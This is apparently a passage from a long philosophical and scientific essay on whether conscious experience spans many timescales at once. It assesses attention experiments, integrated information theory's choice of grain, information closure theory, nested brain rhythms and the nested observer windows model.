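In most of these experiments, people missed one item while attending to another. Testing the multiscale view requires a more specific experiment, in which people attend to one scale of a single object. David Navon ran such an experiment in 1977, using large letters made of small ones, such as a big H built from little S's. He briefly showed people these figures and asked them to identify either the large letter or the small ones. They identified the large letter faster, and conflicting small letters made no difference. When they had to identify the small letters, a conflicting large letter slowed them down.

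The large letter evidently affected even people who were trying to use only the small ones. This counts against the idea that perception simply switches from one scale to another. But the small letters did not affect people who were trying to use the large one, and an unconscious process could also produce the effect on reaction times.

The large scale does not always have the advantage. Ronald Kinchla and Jeremy Wolfe found in 1979 that the small letters have it once the large one covers more than roughly 7 degrees of the visual field, a little less than a fist at arm's length. Attention seems to favour a convenient size rather than large things as such.

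The letters in Navon's figures are also parts in only a weak sense. The large H would still be an H if it were made of dots, whereas swapping the last two letters of "pets" produces a different word, "pest". In 1969 Gerald Reicher showed that people identify a briefly flashed letter more accurately when it belongs to a word than when it appears alone. Here the larger unit helps people identify the smaller one, so attention to one scale need not come at the expense of the other.

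The best-known way attention loses information over time is the *attentional blink*, the tendency to miss the second of two targets in a rapid stream. Singhal used it as evidence for his slow level. Jane Raymond, Kimron Shapiro and Karen Arnell (1992) showed people about eleven letters a second and found that the blink lasted until about 500 milliseconds after the first target. When people could ignore the first target, they usually saw the second.

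The blink lasts long enough to hide a word, which would count against co-presence if it happened in ordinary listening, but it seems to result from picking items out of a stream. Mark Nieuwenstein and Mary Potter (2006) showed people rapid sequences of six letters and asked them to report either two of the letters, such as the red ones, or all six. People asked for two tended to miss the one that came shortly after the first. People asked for all six recalled the letters in the same positions fairly well. Someone listening to a whole sentence isn't picking out particular words, so there is no reason to expect her to miss half a second of speech after each noun. In the click experiment proposed earlier, picking out the clicks could make the listener miss part of the sentence, even if she could otherwise have heard both.

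Attention also changes how long brain activity persists. In *Intrinsic timescales in the visual cortex change with selective attention*, Zeraati, Shi and colleagues (2023) recorded from V4, a visual area in the middle of the hierarchy, while monkeys watched for small changes in whichever striped pattern a cue indicated. Most recordings contained two timescales in the same small patch of cortex, a fast one of about 5 milliseconds and a slow one of over 100. When the monkeys attended to the place those neurons respond to while looking elsewhere, the slow timescale rose from 115 to 141 milliseconds and the fast one stayed the same.

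Under the exponential formula given earlier, the slow part of the activity would be 24% correlated with itself after 200 milliseconds, up from 18%. The change is too small to move a neuron from the timescale of a syllable to that of a phrase. However, attention slowed only one of two processes in the same tissue, which a simple filter that lets more signal through wouldn't do. Zeraati and colleagues used network models to attribute the change to slightly more effective connections between nearby neurons.

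The monkeys attended to places, though, so the experiment didn't test what happens when they attend to something slow. It's also uncertain whether attention lengthens or shortens timescales. *Human attention-guided visual perception is governed by rhythmic oscillations and aperiodic timescales* reports that they get shorter when people direct their attention. Those recordings came from electrodes on the scalp and inside the skull, which pick up much larger populations of cells than Zeraati's did, so both results may be right. The evidence so far shows that attention alters the timescales of brain activity, but not that it matches them to the timescale of whatever a person is attending to.

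### Whether experience overflows report

Ned Block, whose distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness came up earlier, thinks Sperling's subjects consciously saw all or nearly all of the letters but could report only the handful that reached working memory. On his view, experience *overflows* access. If he is right, a limit of four letters, or of ten bits a second, applies to what people can report and doesn't settle how rich their experience is.

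The best answer is that the letters people didn't report may have been available without being conscious. Before the tone, people might have experienced only something like "rows of letters". The tone would then have made one row conscious by directing attention to it. Vincent de Gardelle, Jérôme Sackur and Sid Kouider (2009) found support for this by slipping rotated and mirror-image letters into the rows that people wouldn't have to report. People often believed they had seen only normal letters. Evidently some of what they thought they saw was what they expected to see. Block can say that they experienced the odd shapes without recognising them as odd, and it's unclear what further report could prove him wrong. Dennett and Kinsbourne faced the same problem with the red and green spots.

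Lopez and Montemayor (2024), in *The Integrated Information Theory needs attention*, reject overflow without attention, arguing that every experience requires some form of attention. They cite studies in which attention affects even a short-lived visual memory that researchers had thought independent of it. But they count automatic and involuntary selection as attention. On this broad definition, everything in a rich experience could have received some attention, so the claim that attention is necessary doesn't imply that experience is sparse.

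If Block is right, a strong form of co-presence survives, but only briefly. A listener might hear far more of the last fraction of a second than she could report. But the twelve letters are all the same size, so overflow adds no depth in Vrobel's terms. They also fade within about a second, so overflow doesn't explain how the start of a long sentence could still be present at its end. If Block is wrong, the multiscale view can rely only on what people can access.

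### Averages instead of items

In *What Is the Bandwidth of Perceptual Experience?* (2016), Cohen, Dennett and Nancy Kanwisher proposed, as a compromise, that people see a few things in detail and the rest as *summary statistics*, such as the average size or variety of colours in a group of objects. Dan Ariely had shown in 2001 that people can judge the average size of a set of circles, though they are poor at saying which sizes were in it. Unattended information is therefore compressed and partly kept, which would explain why a crowd looks like a crowd even when you can't describe a single face in it.

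A coarse-grained description takes few bits. If each of fifty leaves can be any of eight equally likely shades, independently of the others, describing every leaf's shade takes 150 bits. Describing the average shade, rounded to one of the eight, takes at most 3 bits.

In an experiment by Zohar Bronfman and colleagues (2014), people remembered letters from one row of a coloured array and also judged how varied the colours were in the other rows. They remembered just as many letters when they did both, so judging the colours seemed to need no extra attention. Hawkins, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Color diversity judgments in peripheral vision*, repeated the result in the centre of vision but found that judgements got worse in parts of the periphery that received little attention. Participants' confidence ratings indicated that they knew they were doing badly there. That fits poorly with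 the idea that people always overestimate what they see at the edges, though people may be more alert to their limits when judging colours in a laboratory than when exploring a street in virtual reality.

Summary statistics may help the multiscale view, because they put large-scale information into experience without requiring all the detail, but an average doesn't contain the individual items. Seeing that the leaves are mostly dark green is different from seeing this leaf as part of that tree. Averages over time also lose the order of sounds, which words depend on. More elaborate statistics can preserve some of the relations between neighbouring items, but they compress less as they preserve more.

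The many-scales view is compatible with selective attention only in a lopsided form. At the focus of attention, a listener could hear a sound in its word and the word in its sentence. Everything else would be present only in outline, as the murmur of other people talking or the bustle of a café. The listener would experience nesting along one branch of the tree at a time, with the rest of the scene co-present at a coarse scale. The missing-colour result shows that even this outline can seem complete when it is mostly wrong.

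### Centre and periphery

*Attentional Organization and the Unity of Consciousness* (Watzl, 2014) answers the objection. Watzl argues that attention gives experience its structure, so selection is part of what makes a point of view possible. Suppose you have an itch while listening to jazz. If you attend to the itch, the music moves into the background. If you follow the saxophone instead, the piano becomes more peripheral, and the itch even more so. Watzl compares this ordering to a stack of books you want to read, with the most important on top.

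He starts from a single relation, which he doesn't try to define in simpler terms:

e₁ P e₂ means that experience e₁ is peripheral to experience e₂

An experience is at a centre if it isn't peripheral to any other. Experiences are *attentionally connected* if a chain of these peripheral-to relations, followed in either direction, links each of them to all the others. Watzl proposes that this connection is part of what it is to be a conscious experience, as a chemical bond is part of what it is to be a molecule.

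Watzl's argument bears on whether there is a single subject. One person's toothache can be worse than another's, and this depends only on how bad each toothache is. Such a relation can't join two experiences into one. If each experience had its own amount of attention, and being peripheral meant having less, then the phonetician's consonant could be peripheral to the secretary's summary even though nobody has both experiences. Watzl argues that being peripheral isn't like that. The brain needs to rank things, and it can do so without first giving each one a score. He adds that, on the most popular account of attention, groups of neurons compete by inhibiting one another.

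Watzl's appeal to the brain only partly succeeds. He takes relative firing rates as an example of ranking without scores, but whether one group of neurons fires faster than another depends only on the two rates, as with the toothaches. Inhibition between the groups is better support because it requires an actual connection between them. He also assumes, for simplicity, that all of a subject's experiences at one time form a whole, so his account can't be independent evidence that they do.

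The main difficulty for the multiscale view is that something can be peripheral to what you attend to without being part of it. While you listen to someone's argument, the refrigerator's hum and the speaker's lisp may both be in the background, but only the lisp is part of the speech. Watzl's relation is the same in both cases. It also holds only between things that someone already experiences, so we can't use it to determine whether a viewer experienced the gorilla peripherally or not at all. The results of Nartker and colleagues are compatible with either.

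On Watzl's account, a listener who turns from a speaker's argument to the speaker's lisp may be rearranging one experience, with the argument still in the background, rather than switching between scales without noticing the gaps. This is compatible with both co-presence and a single subject, provided co-presence doesn't require the scales to be equally prominent. Experiencing the scales as nested also requires a relation between them that stays the same when attention shifts. For example, the "s" in "sentence" is part of the word whether she attends to the sound, the word or the rain outside.

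## Whether experience has one timescale or many

Neuroscientists can describe a brain as billions of cells changing every few milliseconds, or as a few hundred regions changing every second. A description's *grain* is the size and duration of its units. Theorists disagree about whether one grain has a special connection with consciousness or whether slow and fast activity contribute to an experience together.

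If brain activity were conscious at only one timescale, the multiscale view could still be true, because a brain state that lasts a fifth of a second might represent a whole phrase. But a single timescale would rule out the simplest explanation of the view, that people hear syllables and sentences together because brain activity at both speeds is conscious.

### The grain with the most causal power

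Proponents of integrated information theory (IIT) start from features they think every experience has, such as unity and definite borders. They then look for physical systems whose parts affect one another in a way that has the same features. A quantity called φs measures how much more a whole system constrains its own past and future than its parts would if the system were cut at its weakest point. A system made of two independent halves has a φs of zero.

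Many overlapping systems in a brain have some φ. According to IIT, only the one with the highest value is conscious, a rule called *exclusion*. In an example from *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), a unit called A scores 0.06 alone, 0.17 together with B, and 0.13 together with B and C. The pair is therefore the conscious system, and C is not part of it. The rule also applies to grain, so if the same cells score higher as groups changing every tenth of a second than as single cells changing every millisecond, only the groups count.

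Hoel, Albantakis and colleagues (2016) argue in *Can the macro beat the micro?* that a summary of a system can have more causal power than the full detail. They build on their earlier work with a simpler measure, *effective information*. To calculate it, you put a system into each of its states equally often and work out how many bits of information the chosen state gives you about the next one.

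Suppose a system has eight states. Each of the first seven is equally likely to lead to any of those seven, and the eighth always leads to itself. If the starting state is chosen uniformly at random, the next state is equally likely to be any of the eight, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the starting state still leaves an average of 7/8 × log₂ 7, or about 2.46 bits, so the effective information is about 0.54 bits. Grouping the first seven states into one leaves two states, each of which always leads to itself, and raises the effective information to 1 bit.

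The whole gain comes from choosing the states with different frequencies in the two descriptions. The eighth state came up one time in eight in the detailed description and one time in two in the coarse one. If it comes up one time in eight in both, both give 0.54 bits. Merging states can never add information as long as the frequencies stay the same. A defender can reply that if a system has two real alternatives, each should come up equally often, but this assumes that the merged states are real alternatives, which a sceptic doubts.

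Hoel and colleagues therefore add requirements, including integration. Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi (2018), in *Black-boxing and cause-effect power*, found that coarse descriptions can also have more cause-effect power than fine ones when the coarse units are "black boxes", defined only by their inputs and outputs.

### What counts as a unit

Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic units*, set out rules that prevent a theorist from making a coarse unit out of unrelated cells. A coarse unit can combine several small units, several time steps or both. It must have exactly two states, because extra states would let fine-grained causal power count at the coarse level. It must also have a higher φs than any system made from its own parts.

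Four small units in a square, each strongly affected by its horizontal neighbour, illustrate the last rule. With no vertical connections, each unit scores 0.024 by itself and each vertical pair scores 0, so a vertical pair isn't itself a unit. A very weak vertical connection raises the pair's score to 0.005, still lower than its members' scores. The pair scores higher than its members and becomes a candidate only when the connection is strong.

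A conscious system has to meet a stricter standard than a unit. It must beat every overlapping system, whether larger, smaller, finer or coarser.

The most important detail for the multiscale view is that units of one conscious system can differ in grain. A unit that changes every 10 milliseconds could belong to the same system as one that changes every 200. But a small unit can't belong to two coarse ones, or count as a separate unit alongside the coarse one that contains it, so the theory doesn't allow fast units nested inside slow ones within a single subject.

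That restriction applies to the brain and may not apply to what people experience. In *Why does time feel the way it does?* (2024), Renzo Comolatti, Matteo Grasso and Giulio Tononi argue that a network whose connections run mainly in one direction could account for our sense that time flows. In their analysis, the short conscious present contains moments that include other moments. If they are right, an experience could have nested contents even though its physical units all have the same grain.

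### Finding the grain in a real brain

Northoff and Zilio (2022), in *From Shorter to Longer Timescales*, report that IIT currently predicts a grain of about 100 to 300 milliseconds for human experience. Tononi and his colleagues took this figure from how long a moment of experience seems to last, not from calculating φs in a brain. They predict that φs will be highest at that grain.

Nobody can check this directly, because there are too many candidates. Even a coarse unit built from two small ones over three time steps has 2⁶⁴ − 2 possible definitions, or about 18 billion billion. So researchers have to use a few signals and simplified measures.

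Leung and Tsuchiya (2022), in *Emergence of Integrated Information at Macro Timescales in Real Neural Recordings*, measured integrated information across timescales in fruit flies, awake and under anaesthesia. They first confirmed in a computer model that integrated information was highest at the timescale of the model's own mechanisms. In the flies, the raw values had no peak, but the ratio of waking to anaesthetised values peaked at 5 milliseconds. The timescale may well differ in people, but the result shows that even in a small brain, finding a peak can depend on whether one uses the raw values or the ratio.

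The measure is also still changing. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) revises φs to take more account of the range of alternative states available to a system, and a different measure could give a different grain. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) agrees with IIT that the right grain must be a property of the system itself, but treats the criterion for choosing it as an open question.

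### Processes that predict themselves

In *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness*, Chang, Biehl and colleagues (2020) start from the fact that people experience neither the firing of their individual neurons nor anything as large as the interactions of a group of people. They propose that a process is conscious if it carries information about its surroundings and its next state can be predicted from its current one without further information from those surroundings.

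Call the process Y and its environment E. The notation I(A; B) stands for the number of bits that B gives you about A, and a vertical bar means "if you already know". The score is

I(Y_next; E_now) − I(Y_next; E_now | Y_now)

The term on the left is the information the environment provides about the process's next state. The term on the right is how much of that information is missing from the process's present state.

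Suppose the environment is a fair coin tossed at every step, and the process copies each toss one step later. The present toss determines the process's next state, so it provides 1 bit of information about that state. The process's present state shows only the previous toss, which doesn't help predict the next state, so even if you already know the present state, the present toss still provides 1 bit. The score is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

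If the environment is instead a light that alternates regularly between on and off, and the process stays in step with it, the light's present state predicts the process's next state, which again gives 1 bit of information. The process's own present state predicts it equally well, so the light adds no further information and the score is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The present state of a clock ticking regularly beside the coin-tosser also predicts the clock's next state perfectly, but the clock carries no information about the coin, so it scores 0 − 0 = 0.

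A photocell that copies the alternating light one step late also scores 1 bit, even though it would stop alternating if the light did. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that copying a predictable input is enough, and that some passive systems could therefore be conscious. They expect this to be rare because real senses give noisy and incomplete information. Taken literally, though, the theory implies that a photocell next to a regularly blinking light is slightly conscious. IIT's proponents can avoid this result because they look at causation, whereas the closure score measures only prediction.

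### Why coarse states score higher

Single neurons are noisy, which makes them hard to predict, but a group of them can be much more predictable. Suppose each of 101 neurons is either active or silent, and at every step each has a 60% chance of doing the opposite of what the majority just did. One neuron's present state predicts its own next state correctly only 52% of the time, which gives about 0.001 bits of information. The majority reverses about 98% of the time, so its present state gives about 0.86 bits about its next state. Tracking only the majority leaves out which particular neurons were active, and that detail is mostly noise.

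A process can also be too coarse-grained. A single on-off variable for the whole brain can carry at most 1 bit, far too little for human experience. At the other extreme, a process consisting of the entire universe in full detail has no environment and scores zero. Chang and colleagues conclude that the highest scores, and human consciousness, occur at some intermediate grain. A process at the level of single neurons would also count if it were predictable enough.

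Unlike IIT, the theory has no exclusion rule. Several processes in one brain can be conscious at once, each at its own grain, if each meets the conditions. This falls short of the multiscale view because it gives several consciousnesses at different scales, not one experience that covers them. The slow process wouldn't perceive the fast one, because on this theory a conscious process is closed off from finer detail that its own state doesn't contain.

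The theory also has trouble counting subjects. Suppose two people are in separate rooms, each with a process that follows its own blinking light and scores 1 bit. Together, the two processes score 2 bits if the lights are independent. Chang and colleagues accept that they can't yet tell whether such a case contains two small consciousnesses, one large one or all three. The theory therefore can't rule out that the phonetician and the secretary are a single subject.

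The evidence is thin. Chang and colleagues cite two experiments that were not designed to test the theory. These found that groups of cells in the salamander retina carry information about both the coming stimulus and their own future activity. This fits the theory's mathematics, but few people think a retina is conscious. If it isn't, the finding suggests that many unconscious processes also score well on the theory's measure.

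### Slow activity around the fast

Georg Northoff and Zirui Huang's temporo-spatial theory has no single privileged timescale. Huang (2023), in *Temporospatial Nestedness in Consciousness*, lists the four mechanisms it proposes:

- *Nestedness*, the organisation of brain activity into slow and fast, large and small.
- *Alignment* of this ongoing activity with events outside, so that a faint sound is audible only if it arrives at a favourable moment.
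- *Expansion* of the brain's response beyond the place and time of the stimulus, which the theory treats as necessary for experience.
- *Globalisation*, which makes the experience available for report.

Huang regards nestedness as the basis of the others. It consists partly of the hierarchy of timescales that the scrambling experiments revealed and partly of *cross-frequency coupling*, in which a slow rhythm affects a fast one. For example, a rhythm of 40 cycles a second might strengthen at each peak of a rhythm of one cycle a second. Each slow cycle then contains 40 fast ones, grouped into a burst. The rhythms are nested in time, like the decoding windows in the speech experiments, but this is not yet nesting in experience.

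Northoff and Zilio use this theory to extend IIT. They accept that 100 to 300 milliseconds may be enough to combine sights and sounds into one content, such as a blue book. They argue that connecting that content with others takes between 300 milliseconds and 3 seconds, and that placing it in the ongoing stream of consciousness takes longer. They think that without this extension, IIT would imply the cinematic model, in which experience is a series of separate moments.

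Their best example, taken from Herzog and his colleagues, is a pair of sentences, "The mouse in my office is broken" and "The mouse in my office is dead". The last word determines whether you imagine a computer mouse or an animal, so the experience depends on words spread over about two seconds. Like Kent and Wittmann, Northoff and Zilio conclude that IIT covers too short a span.

The experience itself need not last two seconds, because a brain state can be shorter than the time it represents, as Dennett and Kinsbourne argued. A proponent of IIT can also appeal to Comolatti and his colleagues' account, in which a short physical state has a structured present as its content. The example shows that a long context can shape a brief experience, and all sides in this debate can accept that.

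Northoff and Zilio's own account implies that at least some slow activity influences experience without being experienced. In their example, a person who hears a bang in a stadium takes it for the start of a race, while the same bang in a forest sounds like a hunter's shot. The earlier context determines which experience occurs, but they call it "pre-phenomenal" because the person isn't directly conscious of it. The multiscale view, however, needs the longer spans to be part of the experience.

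### Activity before the stimulus

Evidence for this kind of influence comes from brain activity just before a stimulus. If a region that responds to faces is already active, people tend to see faces in a drawing that could also be a vase. The strength and timing of the brain's rhythms also predict whether someone will notice a faint image.

According to Northoff and Zilio, the size of the brain's response to a stimulus depends on the level of activity beforehand, so the earlier activity and the new input don't simply add up. For example, a stimulus that raises activity from 10 to 15 may not raise it from 20 to 25. The brain's response to a repeated stimulus also varies from one presentation to the next, and this variation usually drops between 100 and 500 milliseconds after the stimulus. The bigger the drop, the more likely people are to report the stimulus.

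These findings are good evidence that the brain's response to a stimulus depends on activity already under way when the stimulus arrives. They are weaker evidence that long timescales matter, because studies usually measure activity from the last second or less before the stimulus. Northoff and Zilio note that nobody had directly tested whether the non-additive part matters for conscious content, and that researchers still had to find out which timescales go with the stream of consciousness.

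### Sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury

Deep sleep is a difficult case for the idea that nested brain activity produces consciousness, because the nesting should then break down when people lose consciousness. Bernhard Staresina and colleagues (2015) found clear nesting in the hippocampus of epilepsy patients during non-REM sleep, a stage from which people often wake with nothing to report. Slow waves of about one cycle a second grouped faster bursts called spindles, at 12 to 16 cycles a second, and the spindles in turn grouped ripples at 80 to 100 cycles a second.

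The anaesthetic propofol has a similar effect. Patrick Purdon and colleagues (2013) gave volunteers gradually increasing doses and found that slow waves grew much stronger as they lost consciousness. A rhythm of about ten cycles a second then rose and fell in step with the slow waves. So this kind of nesting evidently isn't sufficient for consciousness. Huang makes the more cautious claim that certain changes in the coupling may lead to a loss of consciousness. To make this testable, he would have to specify beforehand which kinds of coupling support consciousness.

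Measurements of how long brain activity persists don't give a simple answer either, because they conflict on whether timescales lengthen or shorten during unconsciousness. Federico Zilio and colleagues (2021) found longer intrinsic timescales in electrical recordings from people who were asleep, anaesthetised or awake but unresponsive after brain injury. They didn't find longer timescales in patients whose main problem was paralysis, and they interpreted the lengthening as a sign of reduced sensory processing. Huang and colleagues (2018), who measured blood flow, found longer timescales under light propofol sedation but shorter ones in deep anaesthesia and in patients with disorders of consciousness. The methods may explain some of this disagreement, because electrical recordings and blood flow measurements cover very different ranges of time.

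The organisation of activity across the brain may be a better guide. Huang describes work that sorted moment-to-moment brain activity into eight recurring patterns. In conscious people, activity moves between these patterns along regular paths, including paths between a network engaged with the outside world and one engaged with memory and the self. These two networks become less accessible in unconscious people, whatever the cause. Propofol also weakens the gradient from sensory areas to areas that deal with abstract information. Ketamine weakens it less, and people often report afterwards that they dreamed under it.

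This comparison is useful because it separates being unconscious from being unable to respond. But a drug changes blood flow, chemistry, arousal and the strength of connections as well as the timing of activity. If consciousness and some pattern of timescales disappear together, the drug may have caused each loss separately.

Adenauer Casali, Marcello Massimini and colleagues (2013) stimulated the cortex with a magnetic pulse and measured the complexity of the electrical response. The response is rich and widespread in waking people and much simpler in dreamless sleep and under several anaesthetics. This makes the measure useful for testing consciousness in patients who can't respond. But it combines complexity across space and time, so it can't isolate the contribution of any one timescale.

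Michelle Redinbaugh and colleagues (2020) woke anaesthetised monkeys by stimulating part of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, about 50 times a second. This is evidence that the thalamus helps cause the waking state. But the stimulation changed activity at many frequencies and restored arousal along with any experience the monkeys had. To show that nesting matters, someone would have to disrupt the relation between slow and fast activity while leaving each at its normal strength, and find that experience changed. The evidence on timescales so far is mostly correlational.

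### Pictures of different lengths

In its experiment, the Cogitate Consortium varied how long people saw something. Supporters of IIT and of global workspace theory agreed in advance on which results would count against each theory. The consortium published the outcome in 2025 as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes while watching for occasional targets. Each picture stayed in view for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and was easy to see. The researchers scanned 120 people with fMRI, recorded the magnetic fields around the heads of another 102, and recorded from electrodes inside the skulls of 34 patients.

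IIT predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay active, and in synchrony with one another, for as long as the picture was in view. Global workspace theory predicted that the front of the brain would respond briefly when the picture appeared and again when it disappeared, because each change updates the workspace.

| | What fitted | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated information theory | Responses in occipital and lateral temporal cortex lasted as long as the picture | Areas at the back of the brain did not stay in synchrony |
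| Global workspace theory | Frontal cortex carried information about the type of picture, and synchronised with early visual areas | There was generally no second response when the picture disappeared, and frontal cortex carried little information about some visible details |

The missing synchrony matters for IIT because its proponents attribute experience to how brain areas affect one another, not just to activity within each area. Defenders of global workspace theory can say that a picture's disappearance may never have entered the workspace because people had no reason to notice it. That is possible, but the theory's supporters had agreed to the prediction.

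The sustained response is also weaker support for IIT than it looks. Since participants could see every picture, the researchers couldn't compare a seen picture with an unseen one of the same length. Visual areas might respond for 1.5 seconds to a picture shown for 1.5 seconds, whether or not the person experiences it.

The experiment provides almost no evidence on whether experience has one grain or many. Nobody calculated φs at different grains, and a constant response for 1.5 seconds could consist of seven or eight separate 200-millisecond states with the same content. The pictures also didn't change while they were in view, so they had no short events inside longer ones. With short melodies instead, researchers could look for activity that lasts as long as a note, activity that lasts as long as the phrase, and a relation between the two that disappears when the listener no longer hears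 the phrase.

### New proposals

Several proposals from 2026 address these gaps, mostly with little new evidence. The work on intrinsic units is the most exact, but its examples are small simulated systems. It gives a more precise version of the claim that φs selects a grain, but it doesn't show which grain φs selects in a brain.

*Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (Kearney, 2026) derives parts of an earlier version of IIT from a principle used in physics and connects them with theories of the brain as a predictor. It cites an experiment on cultured neurons in which integrated information rose and fell with how much new input changed a model's predictions (correlation 0.88). This suggests that the two approaches may measure related things. But neurons in a dish can't report an experience, so the correlation gives no reason to prefer one timescale of consciousness to another.

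In *Consciousness emerges from temporal integration across biological scales*, López Parra (2026) proposes a hierarchy of time windows that extends down to single cells. The paper includes a formula in which the capacity for consciousness is the product of bodily coherence, the number of active units, the strength of their connections and the length of the time window. The units of measurement don't match, and López Parra presents the formula as a way of organising ideas, not as a law. But even as a rough guide, it awkwardly implies that doubling the window doubles the capacity for consciousness, although the paper defines the window as the *minimum* time that integration needs.

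Kidney cells that received chemical pulses several minutes apart switched on genes associated with memory, while cells that received the same stimulation all at once did not. López Parra doesn't infer that the cells are conscious, and calls the link between cellular memory and the state of the whole body a hypothesis that still needs testing. The durations also don't fit a simple hierarchy in which smaller things have shorter timescales, because the cell's window lasts seconds to minutes, whereas perception in the whole brain takes 100 to 300 milliseconds.

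*Temporal Depth and Intrinsic Dominance* (2026), a self-published paper, makes a claim that is easier to test. It proposes that a brain's model of the world becomes conscious only if slow activity contributes heavily to the brain's overall dynamics and originates mainly inside the brain. The paper describes these conditions as necessary but not sufficient, and presents no new data for them.

The paper's main evidence is that anaesthesia and deep sleep make the brain's activity less persistent. Zilio and colleagues' findings on electrical activity conflict with this, as do Huang and colleagues' findings on light sedation. The slow waves of deep sleep are also a problem, because they are strong and originate inside the brain. The paper attributes the loss of consciousness in deep sleep to a collapse of slow persistence, but during slow-wave sleep that persistence can be stronger than before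 the person fell asleep. Slow internal activity could still be necessary for consciousness, because a sleeper could lack something else that consciousness requires.

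## Two theories of a single view over many levels

Riddle and Schooler (2024), in *Hierarchical consciousness*, propose that a brain contains many nested observers, and that a person's unified experience belongs to the one at the top. Ron Cottam, Willy Ranson and Roger Vounckx, who study living systems, have argued for some thirty years that an organism deals with the world through a simplified view assembled from all its levels. Theories that look for a single conscious grain leave open how anything at another grain enters an experience. Both groups try to explain this, so they also have to say where the viewpoint is.

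### A mosaic whose tiles are mosaics

Riddle and Schooler picture the mind as a photo mosaic, a large picture made of many small photographs, in which every photograph is itself a mosaic, and so on down. Each picture stands for an *observer window*, a system bounded in space and time that combines information into a single representation. A region of cortex is a window, each neuron in it is a smaller one, and the proteins inside the neuron may be smaller ones still. Larger windows work more slowly. Visual cortex takes in the scene about ten times a second, while a neuron combines its inputs within milliseconds.

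Riddle and Schooler call this the Nested Observer Windows model, and they define its links by three measurements of electrical activity. *Synchrony* holds a single window together. Activity in the window's parts rises and falls at the same rate with almost no delay, so their signals correlate strongly. *Coherence* connects two windows at the same level, which run at the same rate but with a steady delay between them. Riddle and Schooler compare coherence to a conversation, in which people exchange information and keep their own opinions.

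Synchrony and coherence differ in degree. If two regions run at ten cycles a second and one is 10 milliseconds behind, their signals still correlate at 0.81, and Riddle and Schooler give no cut-off for whether that counts as one window or two. Two electrodes on the scalp also often pick up the same source, which looks just like synchrony between two regions. Riddle and Schooler avoid this error when measuring coherence by ignoring any activity without a delay. They can't do the same for synchrony, because activity without a delay is what defines a window.

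Cross-frequency coupling, which Huang's theory also relies on, connects windows at different levels. Suppose the fast rhythm in the earlier example, which strengthens at each peak of a slow wave, has a strength of 3 at the peak, 2 halfway down, 1 in the trough and 2 halfway up. Riddle and Schooler score the coupling as

coupling = | Σ M · e^(iθ) | / N

Here M is the strength of the fast rhythm, θ is the phase of the slow wave (its position in its cycle) and N is the number of measurements. (Their printed formula swaps the two signals' labels, but their explanation makes the intended order clear.) You can picture each measurement as an arrow with direction θ and length M. The arrows for the peak and the trough point in opposite directions, which leaves 3 − 1 = 2, and the two halfway arrows cancel. The score is therefore 2/4, or 0.5. If the fast rhythm had a strength of 2 throughout, the score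 would be 0.

This score doesn't show which rhythm drives the other, although the model needs information to travel up to the slow windows and commands to travel down to the fast ones. The score doesn't identify the content either, since someone hearing "pets" and someone hearing "pest" could produce the same number. A positive score doesn't even guarantee that there are two rhythms, because a single slow wave with sharp peaks contains high frequencies and can also score above zero.

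### Evidence from places, memory and brain stimulation

The example closest to the multiscale view comes from the hippocampus, where fast activity in individual cells represents particular places and a slower rhythm of 4 to 8 cycles a second represents the animal's path. Riddle and Schooler point out that a path is a sequence of places, not a more detailed place. They therefore distinguish *binding*, which combines features into one detailed representation, from *abstracting*, which turns items at one level into a different kind of item at the next. This distinction fits experienced nesting well, because a word is likewise a sequence of sounds. They leave open how abstracting works, and mention sequencing, ordering or "some other yet to be determined process".

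Much of their other evidence comes from experiments that impose a rhythm on the brain, which is more informative than recording one. Ivan Alekseichuk and colleagues (2016) passed weak alternating currents through the scalp over the prefrontal cortex. Spatial working memory improved more when they combined a slow rhythm with a fast one than when they used either alone. Sankaraleengam Alagapan, Riddle and colleagues (2019) used electrodes inside the skull to stimulate the frontal and parietal cortex in synchrony. Time-lagged coherence between the two regions increased, and people did better on a memory task.

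Outside rhythms can help memory too. Andrew Clouter and colleagues (2017) played people flickering films with pulsing sounds, and people remembered them better when the film and sound pulsed together at a rate between 4 and 8 cycles a second.

These experiments are good evidence that the timing of brain rhythms affects memory. They don't test whether the regions are observers, because a brain with no inner observers could also remember better when its parts exchange signals at the right moments. Riddle and Schooler accept that the three signals may be necessary but not sufficient for consciousness.

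Riddle and Schooler also use the model to explain why time sometimes seems to slow down. On their account, attention shifts to faster windows, so more seems to happen in each second. Nobuhiro Hagura and colleagues (2012) found that time seemed longer to people making a reaching movement, who also became better at telling brief events apart. In Eagleman's tower experiment, time seemed longer but this ability didn't improve. Riddle and Schooler suggest that fear shifted attention to faster windows in that experiment without speeding up the windows themselves. That could be right, but the explanation fits both results only because nothing in the model determines beforehand which will happen.

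### What would count against the model

When readers' minds wander, their eyes keep moving across the words and they turn the pages, but afterwards they have no idea what they read. Riddle and Schooler predict that the windows handling the words won't show cross-frequency coupling while nothing reaches the higher windows. Experimenters could test this by interrupting readers at random, asking whether they had been following the text, and comparing the brain activity just before each answer. If coupling were equally strong whether or not readers were following, that would be serious evidence against the model, because their eyes do much the same thing either way and only what they take in differs.

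However, the experimenters would need to choose a measure in advance. Phase can couple to phase, and strength to strength, as well as phase to strength, and Riddle and Schooler don't know whether all three kinds of coupling serve the same function. With three measures and many pairs of frequencies to try, at least one combination would probably show a difference by chance.

Another prediction is that disrupting synchrony in the top window should remove conscious experience but leave the regions below working, much as in sleepwalking. If people still described normal experiences while the slow rhythm was disrupted, the model would be wrong about where consciousness occurs.

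Anaesthesia and deep sleep are difficult cases for the model, because slow activity gets stronger in both. Riddle and Schooler respond that the slow activity suggests consciousness is still present but cut off from the cortex, perhaps with only abstract content of its own. This makes the model hard to refute, because even a patient who reports no experience can be said to have had one that was cut off from the outside world. They suggest testing whether coupling weakens as anaesthesia deepens. The propofol results described earlier suggest the model might fail a simple version of that test, because some coupling between slow and fast rhythms appeared as people lost consciousness.

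They also propose a test for several streams of consciousness in one person. Someone with dissociative identity disorder, a condition in which a person seems to have several personalities, could hold a list of digits in mind as one personality while counting backwards as another. If neither task interfered with the other, separate streams would be more plausible, though separate mental resources would be enough to explain the result. People can walk and talk at the same time, and few conclude from this that walking involves a separate stream of consciousness.

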